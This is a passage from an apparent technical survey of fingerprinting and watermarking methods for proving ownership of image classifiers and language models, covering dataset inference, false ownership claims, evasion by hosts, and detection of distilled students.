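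### Evidence from the training data

Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) argue in *Dataset Inference* that every stolen copy contains some knowledge of the owner's private training data, because the source model learned from that data and the copy learned from the source model. They expect this whether the thief modified the model, extracted it or stole the data itself. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training pictures, so a copy's predictions should be harder to change on the owner's private pictures than on new ones.

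Dataset inference can measure how firmly a model holds its label for a picture using only queries. The owner adds random noise to the picture in steps until the suspect model changes its label, and records the distance. Repeating this in thirty random directions gives thirty distances per picture. The owner has already trained a small scoring network on distances from the source model to distinguish private pictures from public ones. A statistical test then checks whether the suspect's scores for the two groups differ. It returns a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the suspect had learned nothing from the private pictures. If the p-value is below a chosen limit, the owner concludes that the model was stolen. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

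Maini and colleagues prove for a simple linear classifier that guessing whether one picture was in the training set approaches chance accuracy as the set grows, while the average over many pictures still gives the right verdict.

The experiment used students extracted with 500,000 pictures from another collection. On CIFAR-10, testing ten private pictures gave p-values of about 10⁻⁴ for these students, whether the thief saw labels or probabilities, and 0.675 for an independent model. On CIFAR-100, the p-value for extracted students was only about 0.1, so ten pictures were too few. Against most attacks, fewer than 50 pictures were enough for a nominal false-match rate of 1%. Testing 100 pictures can take 30,000 queries, which a suspicious host might notice.

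### When an independent model looks stolen

The independent model in that experiment was unusually easy to recognize as not copied, because it was trained on the same 10,000 public pictures that the owner used to train the scoring network. It had therefore learned from the public pictures and not the private ones, the reverse of the pattern that indicates theft in this test.

Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, used a more realistic control. They randomly split the CIFAR-10 training pictures in half, trained the source model on one half and an independent model on the other, and kept the same public pictures. They did the same for CIFAR-100. The table shows results with ten private pictures.

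| Model | CIFAR-10, score difference | CIFAR-10, p-value | CIFAR-100, score difference | CIFAR-100, p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 1.62 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.80 | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Independent model, other half | 1.14 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.32 | 10⁻² |
| Original control, public pictures | −0.29 | 0.46 | −0.37 | 0.67 |

On CIFAR-10, the test gave a model that was not copied a lower p-value than the 10⁻⁴ that Maini and colleagues had reported for models that were. The two experiments used different amounts of training data, but the gap is so large that a stricter p-value threshold seems unlikely to fix the test. Revealing up to 100 private images made the false match more confident, so the cause is a consistent bias rather than chance in a small sample.

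Szyller and colleagues also calculated the false-match rate for a linear classifier with a limited number of noisy features:

P(false match) = 1 − Φ(√(kD) / (2√(2m)))

k is the number of private pictures the owner reveals, D is the number of noisy features, m is the size of the training set, and Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given value. With D = 10 and m = 50,000, the false-match rate is 49% when the owner reveals ten pictures and still 31% when the owner reveals 10,000, a fifth of the private data.

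Training the scoring network on more data and making it larger did not remove the false matches. The test could also miss real theft. A model adversarially trained on the stolen data had a p-value of 0.15 on CIFAR-10, although its accuracy fell from 92% to 86%.

How often this matters depends on how often honest developers have similar data. Szyller and colleagues give the example of two firms that buy synthetic financial records from the same vendor. *Holmes* (2025) reports similar false matches for image models that developers had fine-tuned separately from different public models, probably because the models had learned similar features from similar data.

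### Accusers who want a false match

Those false matches were accidents, but a dishonest accuser can produce them on purpose. A sealed, dated record of the fingerprint, like the one Adi and colleagues recommended, prevents the accuser from inventing a fingerprint after seeing the suspect model. But *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that the accuser doesn't need to see the model. In a false claim attack, the accuser registers a fingerprint that will match unrelated models, including ones that do not exist yet.

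In this attack, the dishonest accuser looks for images that fool as many independent models as possible, whereas the search for conferrable examples rejects adversarial examples that also fool reference models.

Liu and colleagues tested the attack against three thresholds. The lowest threshold is the highest match rate among independent models, the highest threshold is the lowest match rate among copies, and the third is an average of the two groups. For conferrable examples on CIFAR-10, these were 28%, 87% and 57.5%. An independent model with a different architecture and different training data matched the fraudulent fingerprint on 94.3% of its pictures. Match rates under the attack exceeded the average threshold for all six schemes tested and the highest threshold for five of them. The attack also worked on Amazon's face recognition service, where the match rate was 68.4% and the highest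 threshold was 36%.

An accuser's model with 75% accuracy was enough to beat every average threshold against a CIFAR-10 model with 86.3% accuracy. The search took about 14 minutes, after roughly three hours of training ten independent models.

The highest threshold comes from copies that were easy to recognise, because Liu and colleagues made them by fine-tuning the source model on its own labels. A student trained from scratch usually matches the source less often. A judge who wants to catch such students has to lower the threshold, which allows even more false claims.

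The most practical remedy is to stop the accuser from controlling the fingerprint. The judge could generate the secret inputs, or train several independent models and reject any fingerprint that matches them. Adversarial training also gives innocent developers partial protection. It cut the match rate from 94.3% to 32.5%, but lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. The reduced match rate would still exceed the 29% average threshold for the abstract trigger images.

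Fingerprints for language models can also produce false matches. *SELF* (2025) describes an attack on one such fingerprint, HuRef, that made the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B look derived from Llama2-7B. The attacker chose the inputs and changed neither model. *iSeal* (2025) argues that anyone with a model's weights can produce a passive fingerprint and claim to own the model, whereas only the original trainer knows an embedded secret. But Liu and colleagues also defeated watermarks, so a secret is not enough if the accuser chooses the test inputs; in *iSeal*, the judge assigns them.

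### FIT-Print and the registered target

Some fingerprints compare the outputs of two models on chosen pictures and call the suspect a copy if the outputs are close enough, whether or not the answers are correct. In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) attacked three of these fingerprints by changing each picture slightly to make its correct label more obvious. Any competent model then gives the same confident answer and looks like a copy.

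The attack brought unrelated models closer to the source model in all six tests. With the ModelDiff fingerprint on pictures of dog breeds, their distance from the source fell from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for real copies. In three tests, though, unrelated models stayed further from the source than the average copy, so whether a false claim of copying succeeds in those tests depends on the threshold.

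Shao and colleagues attribute false matches to the freedom these tests allow, since any set of pictures on which two models agree can serve as evidence. Their defence requires the developer to register a specific target with a trusted third party, together with the model, the test pictures and a date. The default target is a 16-by-16 logo of a file and a pen, stored as 256 values of +1 or −1. The developer alters the test pictures until the source model's outputs reproduce the logo. This process also uses modified copies of the model, such as fine-tuned and pruned ones, so that their outputs reproduce the logo too.

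The method has two versions, FIT-ModelDiff and FIT-LIME. In FIT-ModelDiff, each value comes from a picture and an altered copy of it. The verifier computes the cosine similarity of the model's outputs for the two pictures and subtracts about 0.92. A positive result is recorded as +1 and a negative one as −1, so the alteration must barely affect the output for some pictures and change it substantially for others. Pictures that every model finds easy would tend to give the same value each time and could not encode a logo. FIT-LIME hides different parts of a picture and estimates how much each of 256 rectangles affects the model's uncertainty. The sign of each estimate gives one value.

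The verifier counts the share of wrong values, called the bit error rate, and declares the suspect a copy if it is below a threshold τ. For a target of k values, they choose τ so that

Σ (from d = 0 to ⌊τk⌋) C(k, d) (1/2)ᵏ ≤ κ

where C(k, d) is the number of ways to get d values wrong and κ is the accepted probability of a false match. With k = 256 and κ = 10⁻⁹, τ is 0.316, which allows 80 wrong values. A model that produced random values would get 128 wrong on average, with a standard deviation of 8, so 80 is six standard deviations below the average.

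Shao and colleagues tested both versions of their fingerprint on 48 reused models, eight of them extracted, and both versions identified all 48. The table compares their results on extracted copies and independent models with those of other fingerprints.

| Fingerprint | Extracted copies identified (of 8) | Independent models flagged (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | 50% | 30.6% |
| MetaV | 87.5% | 4.8% |
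| ModelDiff | 50% | 4.0% |
| Zest | 25% | 7.6% |
| SAC | 100% | 39.6% |
| ModelGiF (needs white-box access) | 100% | 0.0% |
| FIT-ModelDiff | 100% | 0.0% |
| FIT-LIME | 100% | 0.0% |

A high detection rate means little by itself. SAC caught every extracted copy, but it also flagged 40% of the innocent models. FIT-Print avoided this trade-off, but on a small and fairly easy test. Its eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 69%, and its zero false matches in 144 comparisons are compatible with a false-match rate as high as about 2%. In the illustration above, a 2% rate would mean flagging about 20 innocent models alongside the ten surrogates.

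The 144 independent models also differed a lot from the models they were compared with. Shao and colleagues had four source models, one for each combination of two architectures and two tasks (recognising flowers and dog breeds). For each source model, the independent models were the 36 copies of the other three. Two thirds of these copies came from a source model for the other task, and none came from one with both the same architecture and the same training data. Shao and colleagues therefore did not test the hardest case, a competitor who trains the same kind of network on the same kind of data.

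The guarantee of one false match in a billion assumes that an independent model's values are as random as coin tosses. That looks reasonable when the verifier sees the full outputs, where independent models got 50% to 57% of the values wrong on average. The assumption fails when the verifier sees only the top label. Under FIT-ModelDiff, independent models then got only 36.9% of the values wrong, or about 94, and the limit for a match is 80. Neither version produced a false match in that setting, but the margin is much smaller than the formula suggests.

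Limited evidence suggests that fingerprints can resist deliberate false claims. Shao and colleagues gave the accuser independent models trained on ImageNet to help the logo transfer to unrelated models, but the error rates there hardly changed. They expect targeted fingerprints to resist such attacks because adversarial examples that must produce one particular answer transfer less well. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, however, images aimed at one label still matched 69.3% of the time on an unrelated CIFAR-10 model. Producing 256 specified values is much harder than producing one label out of ten, but Shao and colleagues have no proof that it is hard enough. Their scheme also needs a trusted registry, which does not exist yet.

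### A weaker model with another model's fingerprint

The party being tested can also want a match. Customers who rent a language model from a hosting company can use a fingerprint to check that the company is running the model they paid for. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) studies fingerprint spoofing, in which a host advertises a strong model but secretly runs a cheaper one trained to show the stronger model's fingerprint.

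The cheaper model often fooled the auditing methods tested, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks changed little. Imitating a model from a different family was harder, and frontier-scale models were not tested. The paper argues that a small model cannot imitate a large one on every question, but that customers can afford only a limited number of questions and fairly simple ways of judging the answers.

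This kind of match is false only for a customer checking which model a host is running. The cheaper model did learn from the stronger model's answers, so the stronger model's owner might rightly count it as a student, but the customer needs a test that rejects it. A fingerprint designed to survive extraction is therefore a poor test for this purpose.

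## Fingerprints for language models whose weights are released or stolen

Many developers publish the weights of their language models under licences with restrictions, such as a ban on commercial use. If a company serves such a model through an API without permission, the owner can send it questions but cannot inspect its weights. Weights also leak. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) cites miqu-1-70b, an internal model that its owner had shared privately with early users before an anonymous user posted it on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2024. The paper also cites the dispute over Llama-3-V, whose developers withdrew it after outsiders used black-box fingerprinting to trace it to MiniCPM-V.

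Owners whose model weights have been released or stolen have good reasons to leave extraction out of their threat model. A host who has the weights can serve the original model immediately, while a distilled copy would take extra work and probably be worse. Copying a language model with tens of billions of parameters also takes far more computation than the ten-dollar extraction of an ImageNet classifier.

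A fingerprint that only has to stay in the weights, and doesn't have to survive extraction, also gives a better test. The owner can make it as unusual as they like, so an independently trained model will almost never match it.

The host will probably still change the model, more often for business reasons than to hide its origin. Hosts fine-tune models for particular customers, merge them with others, and quantize or prune them to save money. Many also add a system prompt, standing instructions that come before every conversation. The fingerprint has to survive all of this. It also has to be in the weights. Sellers of API access can mark a model's answers as they leave the server, to detect other models trained on them, but an owner who no longer controls the model cannot.

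### Secret questions and memorised answers

The usual way to embed a fingerprint in a language model is to fine-tune it until it gives a secret answer to a secret question. Instructional Fingerprinting, an early scheme, uses eight questions made of random characters from several scripts, each with a request to decrypt the message. The model learns to give the same reply to all eight, such as a sentence ending in the Japanese word for hedgehog. It also learns to answer other random strings with an apology, so that they don't trigger the secret reply. The owner counts a suspect model as a copy if any of the eight questions produces the reply.

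Random strings are easy to spot, so later schemes use ordinary questions. Scalable Fingerprinting pairs them with answers that are sensible but unlikely, such as "Deutsch" as the official language of Germany. An innocent model might sometimes give such an answer, so the owner needs many pairs. With 1,024 of them, the number of matches m must satisfy

m ≥ √(−(1024/2) ln α) + 1024/3

where α is the accepted rate of false matches. The last term allows an innocent model to match a third of the time, or on 341 questions, and the square root adds a margin. For one false match in 1,000 the margin is about 59, so a copy has to match on at least 401 questions.

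In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) tested both schemes on three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They changed each model in many ways and ran every check five times. The table shows the number of combinations of model and change in which all five checks found the fingerprint. The last column is for their own scheme, a watermark that appears only in French text.

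| Change | Combinations tested | Instructional Fingerprinting | Scalable Fingerprinting | French watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| System prompts | 9 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Quantization | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Rewording or translating questions or answers | 12 | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| Pruning | 12 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Fine-tuning | 18 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Fine-tuning, perhaps the most common change to a model, defeated both older schemes. Owners of language models usually add secret answers after the model is trained, an approach that also produced the weaker marks in Adi and colleagues' image experiments. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the older schemes, because they were designed for models that continue a text, and Gloaguen and colleagues had to adapt them to models that answer questions.

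### A watermark that appears only in French

Gloaguen and colleagues concluded that a fingerprint should not depend on a few memorised answers, so they spread a faint statistical signal over every answer in a domain. In their main experiments, the domain is French text.

The signal comes from an existing watermark for generated text. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, a secret key and the previous token determine a random split of the vocabulary into a green list, with a quarter of the tokens, and a red list with the rest. The watermark adds a bias δ to the raw score of every green token. With δ = 4, the odds of choosing a green token rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, so a 25% probability becomes 95%.

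Normally the software that runs the model adds this bias, so a thief could simply switch it off. Gloaguen and colleagues train it into the weights instead. They keep a frozen copy of the model, apply the watermark to the copy's probabilities, and train the model they will release to reproduce them on French text:

L = KL(watermarked copy ‖ model) on French text + λ Σ max(p_model − p_copy, 0) on other text

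The first term measures how far the model's probabilities are from the watermarked ones. The second penalises any token whose probability rises above its value in the unmarked copy, which keeps the mark out of other text. The owner therefore embeds the fingerprint by distillation, with the frozen copy as the teacher.

To test a suspect, the owner sends 1,000 French questions, joins the answers, drops repeated token pairs and counts the green tokens:

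z = (N_G − γL) / √(γ(1 − γ)L)

N_G is the number of green tokens, L is the total number of tokens, and γ is the share expected by chance, here 0.25. Suppose fine-tuning has weakened the mark until only 26% of tokens are green. One answer of 200 tokens then contains about 52 green tokens instead of 50, and z is 0.3, which is no evidence of the mark. Over 1,000 such answers, or 200,000 tokens, the same 26% gives a z of 10.3, which would almost never happen by chance. At GPT-5's prices, the 1,000 questions would cost about 20 cents.

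The fingerprint survived every change that Gloaguen and colleagues tried, including several aimed at this design. The owner could still detect it after fine-tuning on French conversations, and even with a system prompt to reply only in English. A paraphrasing model built to erase this kind of watermark weakened the signal, but about 50 questions were enough to recover it. The questions are also hard to recognise. When Gloaguen and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to pick out suspicious queries, it flagged those of Instructional Fingerprinting but none of the French ones.

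The scheme works best in domains where many next tokens are possible. In mathematics the next token is often nearly certain, so the bias has less effect and the owner needs to ask more questions. A host who discovered that the domain was French could refuse all questions in French, but would lose French-speaking customers.

The tests don't cover merging or distillation. A student trained on the model's French answers might learn the watermark, since the released model learned it in a similar way. Training only on English answers probably wouldn't transfer it, because the second term in the loss is meant to keep the watermark out of those answers.

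### What the mark does to written French

Gloaguen and colleagues reported that their fingerprint barely affected the model's usefulness. On a French benchmark, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.64 to 0.63. In their appendix, however, GPT-5 mini rated the same model's French answers 6.90 out of 10 without the fingerprint and 4.82 with it. They still chose the strong bias because they considered detection more important.

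Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* and looked more closely at the writing. In their version, benchmark accuracy fell from 0.64 to 0.61. They also had GPT-5 score the language of the model's responses to 500 French creative writing prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. The average score fell from 7.76 to 3.73. Perplexity, which measures how hard a text is to predict using another language model, rose from 4.63 to 28.27. A perplexity of 28 means that predicting each token was about as hard as choosing among 28 equally likely ones. The original paper also reported a figure labelled perplexity, but its code computed the average uncertainty over the next token, which hid most of the damage.

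A test with fixed answers is a poor way to detect this problem because the correct choice often scores so far above the others that a bias of 4 cannot change the answer. When the model writes a story, many continuations are possible, and the bias can lift a poor one above all the good ones. With the bias reduced to 2, perplexity was still more than twice its normal value, and at 1 the owner could no longer detect the fingerprint reliably.

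Hwang and colleagues found a better solution in the difference between marking a text and marking a model. A text watermark has to be visible in a single passage, so it needs to affect many tokens. The owner of a model can collect evidence from 1,000 answers and can therefore leave most tokens alone. Their method, called near-tie restriction, adds the bias only to green tokens that the model already rates nearly as highly as its top choice:

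S = {v ∈ G : ℓ(v*) − ℓ(v) < τ}

G is the green list, ℓ(v) is the raw score of token v, v* is the token with the highest score, and τ is the largest gap allowed.

They prove that, for a given total probability, the choice of tokens does not affect the strength of the evidence. Suppose the owner can bias either one green token with a probability of 20%, or a hundred rare green tokens whose probabilities add up to 20%. With δ = 4, the chosen group ends up with a probability of about 93% in both cases, and the KL divergence from the model's original probabilities is the same. But with the rare tokens, the model would usually write an odd word instead of one it might well have written anyway.

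The owner still has the unmarked model, so they can run a suspect's answers through it and count only the positions where its two best candidates were nearly tied. The table compares the versions for Llama-3.1-8B. The percentages for the near-tie versions are the share of positions in the French training text that count as nearly tied. A z above 4 counts as detection, a threshold that gives about three false matches in 100,000.

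| Mark | Judged quality | Perplexity relative to unmarked model | z, unchanged model | z, after French fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.51 | 1.00 | | |
| Original, δ = 4 | 3.52 | 6.09 | 102.39 | 10.72 |
| Original, δ = 2 | 6.40 | 2.16 | 31.11 | 8.05 |
| Near-tie, 30%, δ = 4 | 7.40 | 1.02 | 17.30 | 5.36 |
| Near-tie, 50%, δ = 4 | 7.40 | 1.04 | 31.77 | 10.05 |

The 50% version keeps nearly all of the model's quality and, after fine-tuning, is almost as easy to detect as the original. When Hwang and colleagues instead applied an equally strong bias to randomly chosen green tokens, perplexity rose by 25% rather than 4%, so the gain does not come only from marking fewer tokens. Other models had less to gain. The judged quality of Gemma-2-9B fell from 8.11 to 6.39 with the original mark and to 7.93 with the 30% version.

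They tested three sampling temperatures, three system prompts, two levels of quantization, two pruning methods that each removed half of the weights, and fine-tuning on French conversations. Like Gloaguen and colleagues, they did not test merging or distillation. Fine-tuning damaged the mark in this model by far the most, reducing the original mark's z from 102 to 11. Both groups made only one pass through the French conversations, so a host who trained for longer might weaken the mark further.

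### A host that tries to escape the test

The tests so far mostly involve changes a host might make for convenience. Nasery and colleagues instead consider a host who wants to evade detection. This host has the marked weights, can alter both the model and its answers, and knows how the fingerprinting scheme works, but not which secret questions the owner chose. The host must also keep the model useful, which they measure with four benchmarks covering instruction following, mathematics, science and trivia.

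The attacks targeted ten fingerprinting schemes on Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the share of secret questions for which the owner's check failed.

| Scheme | What the owner asks | What counts as a match | Checks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Random characters to decrypt | A fixed reply | 100% |
| Chain&Hash | An unusual question | A randomly chosen word | 100% |
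| Scalable Fingerprinting | An ordinary question | A sensible but unlikely word | 100% |
| ImF | A natural request | A specific, natural-sounding reply | 100% |
| FPEdit | A short phrase | Another short phrase | 100% |
| MergePrint | A string optimised to survive merging | A fixed reply | 100% |
| RoFL | An optimised string of odd characters | The model's own reply to it | 100% |
| ProFLingo | A common-knowledge question after an optimised string | A specific wrong answer | 100% |
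| EditMF | The protagonist of an invented novel | The invented name | 94% |
| Domain-specific watermark | Questions on health | An excess of green tokens | 65% |

The last scheme is an earlier version of the watermark by Gloaguen and colleagues.

Four types of weakness explain these results. Seven of the schemes look for a memorised answer, so a host who can disturb that answer defeats the check. Models also give memorised answers with unusual confidence, which makes these answers stand out. Training the model to be less confident makes the fingerprint easier to erase by fine-tuning. Several schemes use questions that no real customer would type. Finally, when a scheme's secret answers share a pattern, traces of it can appear in ordinary answers. Nasery and colleagues found a detectable signal in close to 35% of texts that the health watermark was not supposed to affect, compared with about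 1% expected by chance.

The abstract overstates the result when it describes a complete bypass of all ten schemes. The failure rates count single questions, while an owner judges a model on all of them. For the watermark, 35 answers in 100 still passed a check that unmarked text passes about once in 100, so an owner who pooled the answers would still identify the model. EditMF also did better on a Llama model, where only about 70% of the checks failed. With 16 questions, that leaves about five correct names from an invented novel, and an unrelated model would be unlikely to produce even one.

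The result is more serious for the other eight schemes. A looser definition of a match slightly reduced the failure rate for two of them, to about 95% for Chain&Hash and 90% for FPEdit. The attacks on these schemes lowered benchmark scores by at most about 10%, and often by much less.

### The assumption that the host has no equal model

Nasery and colleagues assume that the host cannot run a different language model of the same quality. They explain this with the example of a host who sends every answer through another model for rewording. If that other model is as good as the stolen one, they argue, there was no reason to steal. (Gloaguen and colleagues did test rewording by GPT-5 mini, a model much stronger than the ones they had marked, and their watermark survived it.)

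The assumption also rules out distillation, although they do not discuss it. A host could use the stolen model as a teacher and serve the student instead. The assumption excludes a student as good as its teacher, and if the student is clearly worse, the host has spent money to serve a worse model than the stolen one.

This reasoning works for models the host had before the theft, but not for a student distilled from the stolen model. A host may have no equal model when it obtains the weights, then distill one within a few weeks. The theft would have been worthwhile, and the student may not carry the fingerprint. The assumption therefore does not show that distillation is impractical, because it leaves open how good a student the host could train and at what cost.

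The answer probably depends on the model. The assumption is already doubtful for the models in the experiments, even without distillation, because Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are freely available and similar in size and ability. It is more plausible for a leaked model that is far ahead of every public one. The host could not replace such a model directly, and a student that came close to it might have to be large and expensive.

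Nasery and colleagues end with four recommendations for designers. The secret questions should look like ordinary ones, and the answers should not stand out in the model's probabilities. Verification should not rely on exact memorised answers. Fingerprints should be independent of one another, and an attacker should not be able to discover them by prompting the model. The recommendations don't mention distillation or extraction, and neither does their list of other security risks, which includes merging, fine-tuning and false claims of ownership.

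Following the last recommendation could even make a fingerprint less likely to survive distillation. If the answers to ordinary prompts contain no trace of the fingerprint, a student trained on those answers will not acquire it. In principle, ordinary answers could contain a signal that only someone with the key can detect, which would satisfy both requirements. But the attack on the health watermark shows that a host with the weights can sometimes learn enough about such a signal to suppress it.

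### Passive tests for language models

An owner who released a model without a mark has to rely on a passive fingerprint. Passive fingerprints work very well when the suspect model's weights are also available. *SELF* tests its method on 65 models from seven families in LeaFBench, a benchmark of language models with known relationships. At a 1% false-match rate, the method identified 97.9% of related models. Its main failure was a merged model with only a small contribution from TinyLlama, and the competing methods missed that model too. It is debatable whether such a model should count as derived from TinyLlama.

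Black-box tests are much weaker. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, attribute this to information lost between the weights and the answers. They illustrate the loss with one unit of a network:

Y = f(WX + K)

ZeroPrint fingerprints a language model by replacing words in a prompt with near-synonyms and measuring how much the answers change. The reason for measuring changes can be shown with a single unit whose output is Y = f(WX + K), where X is the input, W is the weight, K is a constant, and f is a function that compresses its input. Y depends on W only through f, but the rate at which Y changes with X is W f′(WX + K), which includes W as a direct factor. The ZeroPrint paper proves, for a single unit and using an approximation, that this rate carries more information about W than Y does. It also reports that ZeroPrint beat earlier black-box methods on LeaFBench,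 a benchmark whose full version has 149 models derived from seven foundation models.

The advantage was less clear when Yang and colleagues compared ZeroPrint with their own method, which scores a suspect model's words under the source model and several reference models. Across six source models, ZeroPrint's ROC AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.83, and it found 39% to 52% of the derivatives with 3% false matches. Their own method found 89% to 93% of the derivatives of three reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. That is close to the results of tests with access to the weights. But on Llama-3.1-8B their method found only 54%, while an older method based on optimised prompts found 74%.

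Yang and colleagues' tests covered system prompts, reworded questions, documents added to the prompt, fine-tuning, merging and quantization, but not distilled copies. DeepSeek distilled one of their three reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, from its larger model R1 by training a Llama model on R1's answers. They treat it as a source model, but it is also a surrogate of R1 if the definition of a surrogate includes distillation, and a modified copy of a Llama model because it started from Llama's weights.

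### Distilled students as derivatives

Huang and colleagues adopt the broader definition for multimodal models, which take pictures as well as text. They borrowed most of their experimental design from LeaFBench, including its settings for modifying models. They list distillation among the modifications and report results for distilled models separately. *SELF*, by contrast, gives only an overall score for each method on LeaFBench, so readers cannot tell how well any method recognises distilled models.

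Huang and colleagues created 64 distilled models by combining four teachers, four training datasets and four smaller students. The students were existing multimodal models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The table compares the results for these models with those for copies made by fine-tuning, merging, quantization or pruning. Detection rates are given at a false-match rate of 1%.

| Method | Access to the suspect | Modified copies, ROC AUC | Modified copies, detected | Distilled students, ROC AUC | Distilled students, detected |
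|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef | Weights | 0.978 | 86.3% | 0.494 | 0% |
| PDF | Weights | 0.931 | 78.6% | 0.500 | 0% |
| REEF | Internal activity | 0.891 | 68.4% | 0.514 | 0% |
| TensorGuard | Gradients | 0.846 | 48.8% | 0.494 | 0% |
| AttnPrint | Internal activity | 0.994 | 96.4% | Not reported | Not reported |
| SEF | Answers | 0.772 | 34.3% | 0.501 | 0% |
| LLMmap | Answers | 0.773 | 31.9% | 0.500 | 1.8% |
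| MET | Answers | 0.564 | 0% | 0.500 | 0% |
| DistillTrace | Answers | Not reported | Not reported | 0.851 | 32.8% |

All seven existing methods performed at chance on the students, and HuRef, the best of them on modified copies, detected none of them. This is expected because the methods test whether two models are similar internally. Each student started from a different model's weights, and distillation changed them only a little, so by these measures it still resembled its starting model.

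Huang and colleagues introduce AttnPrint and DistillTrace for different purposes. AttnPrint measures how strongly a model's text tokens attend to the parts of an image at each layer, which helps distinguish models that share a language component. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B both contain Qwen3-8B, and HuRef gave them a similarity of 0.97, while AttnPrint gave them 0.65. AttnPrint requires access to the suspect model's internal activity, and the published comparison on distilled models does not include it.

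DistillTrace checks whether a suspect model's answers reflect the teacher's preferences. The owner sends the suspect a question and calculates the teacher's confidence in each token of the reply. The owner then does the same with replies from four unrelated reference models and subtracts their average. This corrects for easy questions, which produce replies that any good model would be confident in. If the suspect learned from the teacher, the differences should be mostly positive over many questions, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test gives the probability that chance alone would produce such a pattern. The test by Yang and colleagues uses the same basic idea, which suggests that it might also work on students.

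With 200 questions, costing about 57 cents, DistillTrace identified 21 of the 64 students at a 1% false-match rate. With fewer than 50 questions, it identified almost none at that rate, though the overall ROC AUC hardly improved beyond 25 questions. The detection rate fell to 12% with different system prompts and 10% with different sampling settings, both of which a host might change without touching the weights.

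The method also needs questions similar to those used for distillation, because a student model acquires its teacher's behavior mainly on the tasks it learned from the teacher. An owner who suspects a rival of distilling its model would have to guess those tasks.

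## Antidistillation fingerprinting of language model outputs

A developer who sells access to a language model without releasing its weights shares only its outputs, so a fingerprint meant to detect distillation has to be in those outputs. DAWN did this for image classifiers by returning a few wrong labels. Text offers more options because at many points in a sentence several words would work equally well, and the developer can use a secret key to bias the choice between them. A student model trained on enough of this text learns the same preferences, and the developer can then test a suspect model for them.

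### Green lists and what students learn from them

The French watermark of Gloaguen and colleagues uses the same signal as the green-list watermark, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023 for recognising machine-written text. Before each token, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine a green list of tokens, which a bias δ makes more likely. Anyone with the key can detect the watermark by counting green tokens.

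Suppose a text ends in "the cat", and the model gives "sat" and "slept" equal probability. If "sat" is green and "slept" is red, a bias of 2 makes the model write "sat" 88% of the time. A student trained on many such sentences learns to do the same, because training pushes its probabilities towards the frequencies in the text. The owner doesn't need a trigger, since every ordinary answer contains a little of the mark.

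But the student has to learn each green list separately, since the list after "the cat" is unrelated to the list after "the dog". The number of lists depends on the window, which is the number of preceding tokens that determine each list. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a window of one token produces 32,000 lists and a window of two produces about a billion.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*. They generated 640,000 watermarked passages of 256 tokens with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then trained a second copy of the model on them. For 200-token passages from each model, they computed a p-value, the probability that unwatermarked text would contain at least as many green tokens.

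| Window | Bias δ | Median p, teacher's marked text | Median p, student's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens (one fixed list) | 2 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 1 token | 2 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 token | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.02 |
| 2 tokens | 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 |

An unmarked model would have a median p-value of 0.5. With a window of two, the student learned a little of the mark, but not enough to detect in a single passage. The student's training text contained about 164 million tokens, far fewer than the number of lists. A fixed list transferred almost perfectly, but shorter windows make the text more repetitive. Someone copying the model could also discover a fixed list by counting which words the model overuses.

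The same inheritance makes it harder to trace a text by its watermark. Gu and colleagues watermarked the answers of Llama 2-Chat, which refused every harmful request in their test, then removed the refusals and trained another model on the rest. That student complied with 71% of the harmful requests, and its harmful answers carried the teacher's watermark, with a median p-value of 0.002. The watermark therefore doesn't show whether the teacher or a student wrote a text. An owner who queries a suspect model directly doesn't have this problem, because the owner knows which model is answering.

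### Finding a faint mark

In practice, students may see much less marked text than this. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) trained a student on a mixture of marked and unmarked text. Llama-2-chat 7B generated 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens, and the original Llama 7B trained on them for three epochs. The watermark had a window of two and a bias of 3.

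Counting green tokens in the student's ordinary output is a weak test, because the student shows the mark only after token pairs that appeared in the marked text it was trained on. Sander and colleagues therefore test the student in those contexts. If the owner has the student's weights, they feed it marked text and check which token it predicts at each position. If not, they prompt the student and count only the tokens that follow pairs common in the teacher's marked text. They score hundreds of thousands of tokens, which takes on the order of 10,000 questions with query access.

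The results also depend on whether the owner kept the answers the thief received. The table gives the share of marked training text at which the test reached the stated p-value.

| Owner's records | Access to the student | Marked share of training text | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the thief's answers | Weights | 1% | Below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Kept the thief's answers | Queries only | 1% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
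| None | Weights | 5% | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| None | Queries only | 10% | Below 10⁻⁵ |

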